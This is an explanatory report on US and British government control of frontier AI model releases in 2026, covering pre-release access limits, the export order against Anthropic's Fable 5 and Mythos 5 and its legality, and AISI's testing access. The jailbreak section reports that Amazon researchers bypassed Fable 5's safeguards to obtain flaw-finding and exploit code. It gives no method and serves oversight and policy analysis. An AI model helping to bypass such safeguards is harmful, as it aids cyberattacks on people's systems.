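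CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December to set deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce controls that keep models out of systems they should not enter. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. None of the reported commitments concerns trusted partners.

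The accord does affect access for people who test models. In November OpenAI agreed to let four outside evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) examine its internal systems. It said this was partly to meet its commitments under the accord. Apollo will see some unreleased models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Unlike trusted partners, who use models for their own work, these evaluators will look for faults in OpenAI's models and safeguards.

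The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has struggled. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported in November that it had no permanent leader. One director had lasted only days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

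Two former government officials told Associated Press that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics worry that political appointees could alter or suppress the centre's findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it attention and money. Associated Press didn't identify the office. If it is one of the offices that ask companies to hold models back, the centre will be a weaker check on whether those requests are justified.

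The centre has also stopped publishing its research. In June, administration officials told it to pause public reports on models while they implemented the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The government can still restrict a model, because the order gives the decision on covered models to the NSA, but the public has less evidence about whether a restriction was necessary. In Britain, by contrast, AISI published its results for Mythos Preview the same month Anthropic announced the model.

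### Security, customers and China

The administration's security case for limiting GPT-5.6 was that the model had "Mythos-like" capability, in the words of an Axios source, and officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, so it would have been strange for the government to ignore a similar model from a competitor.

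OpenAI's tests partly support the comparison. On ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while using about a third as many output tokens. In tests on the Firefox and Chromium browsers, it found bugs and some components of an attack but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below its "Critical" cyber threshold, though it acknowledged that benchmarks can't capture every way people might combine the model with other tools.

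These results justify careful testing more than they justify government approval of individual customers. OpenAI planned to keep testing its safeguards with human experts during the preview, so the delay had a use regardless of who was on the list. Thirteen days was a very short head start for defenders, and people outside the group of roughly 20 were responsible for most of the world's important software. Government testers may have found a serious problem and had it fixed in that time, but if so, they have not told the public.

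Altman similarly wrote on X that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but that he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to a Reuters story carried by TechCentral. In its launch post, OpenAI objected that such a process keeps the best tools from businesses, developers, cyber defenders and foreign partners. It said it was complying because doing so was the best route to a wider release within weeks.

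OpenAI doesn't object to picking customers in itself, since it does so in Daybreak. It also loses revenue when a release is late. Still, one can reasonably argue that officials would be too cautious, because they would probably be blamed for admitting a customer that later caused a disaster, while hardly anyone would notice if they excluded an honest company. Companies have the opposite bias. CNBC notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have often given early access to major business customers, who may be valuable to them for reasons that have little to do with defending the public.

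Sacks worries more about competition. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented its Kimi K3 model in July, he called it "concerning" and warned that the rest of the world would not follow American rules "if we bog ourselves down". The model had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6, according to CNBC, and beat the American models on at least one independent benchmark.

Kimi K3 is good evidence that Chinese developers were close behind, but it doesn't show that US gating helped them catch up, because Moonshot unveiled the model only six and a half weeks after Trump signed the order and must have begun work on it well before then. Sacks's warning makes more sense as a prediction. If each American model waits several weeks while a comparable Chinese one is available at once, some customers will switch, and the delay will protect them less. Sacks is not neutral, since he invests in technology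 companies and had reportedly opposed the May draft. In comments quoted by O'Brien, he accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of alarming everyone about Mythos, but he also conceded that there was "some truth" to the concern about its cyber capabilities.

### How voluntary is it?

The executive order does not legally require developers to take part, but it is less clear whether a leading AI company could refuse without being punished in some other way.

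*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government's recent steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single one does. Its reason is that the government now influences the standards, the early customers and the release date. It starts with the June export controls on Anthropic, which showed every developer what the government could do to a model it disliked. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave up its planned open launch at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release. The secret framework followed in August.

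The article also raises the risk of abuse. Without public rules, the administration could in theory admit the Republican National Committee to the trusted partners before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee. Outsiders would have no way to detect an improper decision. The example is hypothetical, and the article offers no evidence that officials have chosen partners for political reasons. It also acknowledges that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

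The argument is weakest on OpenAI's motive. The think tank is certain that OpenAI took note of what happened to Anthropic, and it would be surprising if it hadn't. But an Axios source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic cut off its models, so some of the cooperation came before the threat. Even so, OpenAI might not have let officials approve its customers without the Anthropic case.

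The most direct evidence of pressure is an anonymous source's claim, reported by Tom's Hardware, that Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing GPT-5.6 without approval. If this is accurate, the word "request" understates the pressure. OpenAI has described its decision as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But a company that needs the government's goodwill for its next release would have reason to say this even if it had been pressured.

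Critics of the arrangement come from both parties. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that the United States has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, with no consistent rules. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who has co-written an AI bill, objected that appointees were deciding "company by company" who gets the newest model. A legal analysis on Mondaq, which publishes law firms' articles, suggested that taking part may be nearly mandatory in practice, because a developer that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

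The arrangement is legally voluntary, but a frontier developer would probably take a large risk by refusing. No company is publicly known to have turned down a request and then released its model without trouble, which would be a clear test. The pressure is probably much weaker on small developers, and the framework is likely to leave many of them out.

"Licensing" is an imperfect name for this, because a normal licensing system has a law behind it, published criteria and usually some way to appeal. An AI company can negotiate with the White House, but a customer that officials turn down may not learn that it was considered, and would not know which rule it had failed to meet.

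Congress may make some of this public. Several senators have written to the administration to ask about the framework. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the industry's ties with the White House. From January, the chairs can subpoena documents, which could include the framework and the list of trusted partners.

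## What happened when the US barred foreign nationals from two models, and was it lawful?

In June 2026 the US government went beyond requests and ordered a company to restrict models it had already released. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to get a licence before letting foreign nationals use either model, and Anthropic switched both off for all users. Lutnick lifted the requirement 18 days later, after Anthropic had added a safeguard and promised closer cooperation. Several lawyers doubt that export law let him restrict the remote use of a model, but no court appears to have decided the question.

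### The order of 12 June

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Officials gave the company less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. The letter required a separate licence for any export or transfer of the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". It threatened criminal and civil penalties and applied until further notice. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

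Anthropic told its customers that the order covered every foreign national, but the wording of Lutnick's letter was slightly different. It left out permanent residents inside the United States, whom export law doesn't count as foreign persons. It also covered every destination outside the country, so Anthropic would have needed a licence to serve even the one American at the hypothetical Toronto security firm, at least while she was in Toronto.

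Under that wording, Anthropic could have kept both models running for citizens and permanent residents inside the United States. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

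### The jailbreak report

The government's case comes mostly from officials' comments to reporters and from David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises Sacks's account, in which a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government showed that it could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He described the result as a working cyber weapon and the export controls as a last resort.

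The partner was Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and rents it computing power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told federal officials about the research. Amazon's stake in Anthropic makes it less likely that Amazon raised a false alarm to hurt it.

In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an administration official gave another reason, saying the model had to remain locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic could fix a hole in its safeguards but could do little about weak government networks, and that weakness would have justified a delay even if the safeguards were perfect. The official also said Mythos had been jailbroken, whereas Anthropic and most later reports say it was Fable 5. Fable 5 is more plausible because Anthropic had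 already lifted the cyber safeguards for Mythos 5 users.

Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), it said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It also said the flaws the model found were minor, relatively simple and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass.

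After more testing, Anthropic reported that its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. In one case, Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do this too, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

If these results are right, the order kept very little from foreign spies, who could have got the same help from a Chinese model. The tests are Anthropic's own, but it says it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Many of them regularly used other models to look for flaws, so they were well placed to judge whether this ability was unusual.

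But the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so officials could reasonably worry that a similar technique might unlock much more. Anthropic answered that testers, including the US government and AISI, had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic has the stronger argument about the specific report, but it had itself warned that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

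Some people suspected that the export order was politically motivated. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. On 27 August a federal judge, Rita Lin, struck down the Pentagon's designation and criticised an "empty invocation of national security", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Her ruling makes the suspicion more reasonable, but it concerned a different department and a different power, and Amazon's warning gave Commerce its own security reason to act.

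### How access came back

The 12 June letter included instructions for applying for licences, but access was restored through negotiation. Officials and Anthropic's staff met by video over the weekend, and the company's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. Fortune (2026) reports that Tom Brown, a co-founder, held talks with Lutnick while the chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a hands-off role, which reduced friction. Officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it addressed their security concerns.

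On 26 June, two weeks after his first letter, Lutnick sent a second. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) mistakenly gives the interval as one week. The second letter lifted the licence requirement on using Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The annex listed more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

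Once the government had approved an organisation together with its foreign staff, Anthropic no longer had to sort the organisation's employees by nationality, which was the practical problem that had made it switch off the models.

| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public | A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers |
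| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US institutions, as Anthropic restored their access |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, while Anthropic sought permission to add others |

The second letter let Anthropic's foreign employees work with Mythos 5 again, but they still needed a licence for Fable 5, even though it has more safeguards. Officials had probably moved from judging the model to judging its users. They knew who was on the Mythos 5 list, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

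Officials had a particular reason to care about the list because, according to Semafor, the United States had earlier objected to Anthropic giving Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirement if circumstances changed, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

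Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. According to Bove, Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the reversals as volatile and confusing to markets, but lifting an emergency order quickly is normally good. The bigger problem for other developers was that Lutnick had published no standard for imposing or lifting the controls, so they could learn little from how this case ended.

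### What Anthropic changed and promised

Anthropic's main technical change was a new classifier to screen requests to Fable 5. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too general to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but Anthropic gives no figure for the increase. Its post describes no change to Mythos 5.

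The fix covers one technique. Anthropic had said from the start that it probably could not make any model immune to jailbreaks, so officials cannot have required immunity before lifting the order. They presumably accepted that the company had dealt with the reported problem and would respond quickly to the next one.

Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that had prompted the order. Outsiders cannot verify this because the centre had stopped publishing its findings.

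It is harder to establish what Anthropic gave the government in return. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", and did not elaborate. When the controls ended, The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments. The company listed four:

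- It will give designated government partners earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them, with its own staff helping the testers.
- It will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share its new safeguards for testing, and send officials its threat reports before it publishes them.
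- It will set up teams to work on shared research priorities and provide computing power for government tests.
- It will work with the government and other companies towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

The list does not specify how many days of early access or how much computing power the government will get. Anthropic describes the commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, so it is unclear how much it conceded to end the order. None of the four commitments gives officials a say over who uses Fable 5, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other Glasswing partners could regain access to Mythos 5.

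Anthropic also began to draft a way to score jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate each technique on four measures: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily people can find it. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon technique is right, the technique would score very low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same things. A shared scale would have made the June dispute more precise, but the government would still have had to decide what score justifies shutting down a model.

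### The two legal grounds

The first letter was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell one company that a specified export needs a licence. The Bureau normally writes rules that apply to everybody, often after asking for public comments, but an is-informed letter is confidential and takes effect immediately. The Bureau had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, where the sales were at least clearly exports.

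Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute on exports of civilian technology with military uses. That section lets Commerce set interim controls on "emerging and foundational" technologies that are essential to national security. A frontier model that can take over a company network could reasonably count as one.

The procedure is more doubtful. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and notified the public, as section 4817(b)(2) requires, before it treated the models as an emerging technology. The models had been public for only three days, so Commerce could hardly have completed a normal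 public notice. It could answer that an interim control would be of little use if the department had to finish that process first.

Lutnick's second ground was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules under the statute. That section lets the Bureau require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will end up with a military intelligence service in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports about the models' hacking capabilities give some factual basis for finding such a risk.

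The problem is the order's breadth. The Toronto firm's Canadian testers work for banks and have no connection with Chinese military intelligence. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using this section to require licences for every foreign person in the world. The government could reply that spies hide their identities and that a Chinese officer could easily use a Canadian account. That is a fair point about a model that anybody can use under a false name, but a much weaker one about Anthropic's own foreign employees, whom the company knows and can vet. Lutnick's letter also did not identify any military intelligence use that the models made possible.

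### Is using a hosted model an export?

Both grounds apply only if somebody exports or transfers a controlled item. When a tester in Toronto sends Fable 5 the code of a bank's login page, the model runs on a computer elsewhere, perhaps in the United States, and she receives a list of flaws but not the model itself.

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might be trying to control, and the law fits them to very different degrees.

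| What the government controls | Whom the control reaches | How well export law fits |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Anyone who receives the file, including Anthropic's foreign staff who work with it | Fairly well, because the weights are the technology itself |
| Particular answers | Foreign users who receive controlled technical information | Plausible, but only for those answers |
| All use of the model | Every foreign user, whatever they ask | Poorly, because the user never receives the model |

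Even the weights must first count as a controlled item. The statute defines technology as information "necessary" to develop, produce or use something, while the regulations use the word "required". Lutnick did not say what Fable 5 was necessary for. The regulations' definition includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces that wording to at least 1996, when it can hardly have referred to AI systems like these. Lutnick also did not rely on the Diffusion Rule's control on weights, which nobody had enforced.

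To restrict access by foreigners inside the United States, the government must rely on the deemed-export rule, which applies only if someone releases technology or source code to them. Anthropic's foreign engineers may well receive such a release if they work directly with the weights, but a customer who only types into a chat window is less likely to.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that ordinary use is probably not a release. In 2016 the Bureau explained that a person does not necessarily receive technology by "merely seeing an item briefly", and that a theoretical chance of getting it is not enough. A Fable 5 user sees neither the weights nor the source code. The article concludes that if there is no release, Commerce had no authority to cut off foreign users inside the United States.

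The Bureau had also published advisory opinions on cloud services in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Under these opinions, remote use of software is not an export if the provider does not transfer the software's technology or source code. The cloud industry has relied on this for years, and the opinions were still on the Bureau's website in June 2026. They do not deal with frontier models, which can do far more than the business software of 2009. But their reasoning depends on what the customer receives, and a Fable 5 customer receives no more of the underlying software than any other cloud customer.

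Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser now at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, went further in a post quoted by Gizmodo, calling the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". As reproduced in HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the letter restricts sending the model abroad, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreign person in the United States. On a narrow reading, Anthropic could have complied by keeping the weights in the United States and away from its foreign staff.

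Few companies would risk criminal charges on that reading with ninety minutes to decide. The second letter also suggests that Commerce meant to cover use, because it listed organisations that could have Mythos 5 again, and Anthropic would not normally give such customers the weights.

The Harvard Law Review article suggests another defence for Anthropic, an exception in the regulations for software that is already widely available. Hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, which seems to support this defence. But the company's best argument is that users never receive the software, which makes it difficult to claim that Anthropic has published it.

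### The government's best argument

The strongest argument for the order probably starts with the model's answers. If a foreign user asks for help with a cyberattack and receives technical information that export law controls, that information has clearly crossed a border. Just Security argues that today's frontier models can probably produce such information, and that this is a security problem even if nobody obtains the weights.

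The government would also have to justify blocking all the harmless answers. It could argue that Amazon had shown the safeguards couldn't be relied on to stop only the dangerous answers, so a temporary ban on all foreign use was the only safe option until Anthropic repaired them. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that officials increasingly see access to advanced abilities as a strategically important transfer in itself. It makes little difference to a country under attack whether the attacker downloaded the model or used it over the internet.

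This is a serious security argument, and it works reasonably well for the small share of answers that might contain controlled information. But Lutnick's order named the two models and did not mention their answers. It also did not identify the equipment or software that the answers would help somebody develop or use, even though the law defines technology by its relation to such items. The argument also depends on how serious the jailbreak was. If Anthropic's tests are accurate, the demonstrated risk was far too small to justify a worldwide ban.

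Another argument is that access could be a slow way of exporting the model through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Anthropic can't easily dismiss this argument, because it has accused Chinese companies such as DeepSeek of distilling its models.

The *Harvard Law Review* article compares distillation with reverse engineering. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. Experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet the deemed-export rule covers only source code. The article argues that if the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make object code a deemed export, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make access to a model one. The comparison isn't perfect, because the Bureau chose to exempt object code and has made no such choice about AI models. But the order also covered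 people who weren't copying the model, such as a lawyer in the Toronto firm who asks for a summary of a contract.

Sanctions law may fit better in one respect, because it can reach services as well as goods. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the law behind those sanctions bars the government from restricting "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter.

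Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. That still seems right for a control on the weights. The legal case for a ban on all foreign use looks considerably weaker, because the government would have to persuade a court to treat a service as a transfer of technology after the Bureau had told companies the opposite for 17 years.

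### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering a bill that would fill much of this gap. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, five months before Lutnick's letter. The bill would let the Bureau control remote access to an item in the same way as it controls an export.

The House bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item over a network from somewhere other than where the item is, according to a summary on Congress Docket. That seems to cover a Canadian who uses a model in Virginia from either Toronto or Seattle. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the government would have to find that the use could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The government would still have to show that the model was an item under its jurisdiction,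 so the bill would not resolve every objection to the June order.

Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the Senate version in December 2025. It may not help with models because it concerns cloud infrastructure, and a company that sells answers from a finished model might fall outside it. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* calls the bill's definition too narrow even for rented chips.

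The bill is only limited evidence that the Bureau lacks this power today. Mayer Brown argues that Congress would otherwise have no need to grant it, but lawmakers sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has. What the House thought in 2026 is also poor evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

But the bill's Senate sponsors said the 2018 law "does not explicitly address remote access", according to *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator McCormick, 2025). The Bureau also supported the bill. Together with the three advisory opinions, this suggests that most people who worked on export controls before June 2026 thought the law did not clearly cover remote use. The bill was still moving through Congress in late July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), and has not become law.

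### Legion LegalTech v. United States

The only known court challenge to the order came from a customer of Anthropic, which was not a party to the case. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion relied on Anthropic's models and had some Canadian developers working in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to ask for a temporary block while the case continued.

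Legion argued that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the law behind US sanctions. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5. Legion further argued that the model and its answers count as "informational materials" that the government may not restrict.

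Its choice of arguments makes sense because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency. A company therefore has a better chance arguing that an official lacked a power than that he used it unreasonably.

Lutnick lifted the controls seven days after Legion sued. No public ruling appears to have followed, and it is unclear whether the case is still active. Courts generally dismiss a lawsuit as moot when the order it challenges no longer exists, but they sometimes make an exception if the government could easily do the same thing again. Legion could point out that four days before lifting the controls, Lutnick explicitly kept the right to adjust them. The government would answer that it acted over one jailbreak, which Anthropic has fixed.

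### What a lifted order leaves undecided

Lutnick withdrew the order so quickly that the legal questions remain as unsettled as they were on 12 June. No court is known to have decided whether a hosted model is "technology", whether a person who sends it a prompt receives an export, or whether a rule about foreign military intelligence can justify a worldwide ban.

The answers matter to many companies besides Anthropic. Mayer Brown warns that if the broad reading is right, the government could require licences for other cloud AI products, especially security tools that find software flaws. A company could also need a licence for foreign employees who maintain its AI systems. On a narrower reading, Commerce was concerned only with models that have unusual offensive abilities. Lutnick did not say in his first letter which reading he intended.

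Developers also don't know what evidence would trigger another order. The four House members asked whether the department had tested other models against the same standard, and whether open-weight models with similar abilities remained in public use. These were sensible questions, since a Chinese model could reportedly find the same flaws. The members also asked who in the administration decides when access can return, and requested answers by 26 June, the day Lutnick let the first organisations back in.

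Anthropic shut out Americans only because it could not tell them apart from everyone else. A developer that had already verified its users' citizenship or permanent residence could respond to a similar order by serving only citizens and permanent residents inside the United States. The order would then be much less disruptive for American customers and easier for the government to leave in place.

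## How have other governments responded, and what gates do they run themselves?

A few companies in the United States and China build the most advanced AI models, so most governments have to ask for access to technology they don't control. In July the Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote that it was unclear whether, and on what terms, even Britain would have access to the most important capabilities. Britain and the EU have since gained access to some models but not others. The EU and China also run their own gates, but these control which models enter their markets, so they give either government little power over a model that its developer doesn't offer there.

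### Britain's testers lose and regain access

AISI, the British testing institute, gets models before release under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. In August, Sandle reported for Reuters that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said this early access covered almost every frontier model. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that another minister told the House of Lords in June that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with both Mythos and Fable before their release.

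Early testing did not protect British users from the US export order of 12 June. Downing Street lobbied Washington for an exemption, but a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. US officials indicated that they were more likely to lift the restrictions for every country at once. They did so for Fable 5, and British customers regained access on 1 July with everyone else.

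On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to US organisations only, and AISI did not get access. This was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

On 24 September Politico reported a likely reason. The Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. It was one of the two White House offices that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint reported that a senior US official told Politico the White House wanted to secure American systems before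 partners received the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model".

AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, but this could still fit the official's account. US agencies could have finished with Astra first. The White House may also have made its request too late to affect that model, since the date of the request isn't public.

For the same reason, it isn't certain that the request explains what happened to Mythos 5.1. The request left Anthropic and OpenAI to choose between shutting out one of the world's best-funded testing bodies and displeasing the White House. Anthropic said in its launch post that it was coordinating with the US government to extend Mythos 5.1 to more domestic and international partners as soon as possible, so officials evidently had some influence over who received the model.

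### What AISI can test now

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its position. According to Rozen, in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, US developers could again give AISI early access to their models without coming into conflict with the administration. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment.

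Narayan officially confirmed this the next day. He said that Britain had worked with the US government and the AI companies "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. He also said that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Argon is weak evidence that access is back to normal, because Politico's report concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google may never have stopped sharing its models. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that the announcement did not specify every model under test. The Telegraph's account covers unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). It remains unclear whether AISI has received Mythos 5.1.

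Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. For Mythos 5.1 it was much longer, at least 40 days from the model's launch to the reported reversal. A tester who gets a model that late can't warn anyone before its first customers start using it.

Asked whether the new arrangement would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. But he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models.

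### Was the delay worth it?

The US has a coherent reason for going first, since every extra organisation with early access adds some risk of a leak. If US agencies need two weeks to patch their networks, making Britain wait that long is a modest drawback.

But a longer wait also has drawbacks for the United States. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that AISI has more overall capacity than the US testing centre. AISI also publishes results, which the US centre stopped doing in June. Keeping a model from AISI therefore removes one of the few public checks on whether the model is as dangerous as officials think.

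Excluding an ally also doesn't prevent theft from the developers themselves. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies lack the security to stop a hostile state from stealing their models. If he is right, the British testers were probably not the weakest point in the models' security.

### Could Britain insist?

AISI cannot legally demand a model unless Parliament passes a law giving it that power. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argues that an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but was speaking about public safety in general.

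A law would work best for models that companies want to sell in Britain. It would have helped much less with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering to anyone there. The government could have threatened to block Anthropic's other models until it handed over Mythos 5.1, but the threat would have hurt British businesses that use Claude and annoyed the administration whose goodwill Britain needed.

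Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, draws a harsher conclusion. He thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that any British strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". The October reversal counts against the strongest version of this view, because lobbying by a friendly government worked. But McBride's longer-term prediction could still prove right, since the White House can repeat its request whenever a new model appears.

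Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should do more work that doesn't depend on early access. Several other national institutes already use Inspect, its free software for testing models. AISI could also help set requirements for British firms that check the AI systems used in critical infrastructure, and study ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do. This work is useful for any testing body, but AISI would do it less well if its staff got access to each new model only when the public did.

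The British government is spending £1.6 billion on domestic AI, of which £500 million goes directly to British AI firms and £1.1 billion to a hardware plan. That may reduce Britain's dependence in some areas, but it is unlikely to produce a rival to Mythos soon. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered AISI's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on AI safety principles during Britain's presidency in 2027, including independent expert checks on developers. President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, so the United States, which has most of the relevant developers, may not agree.

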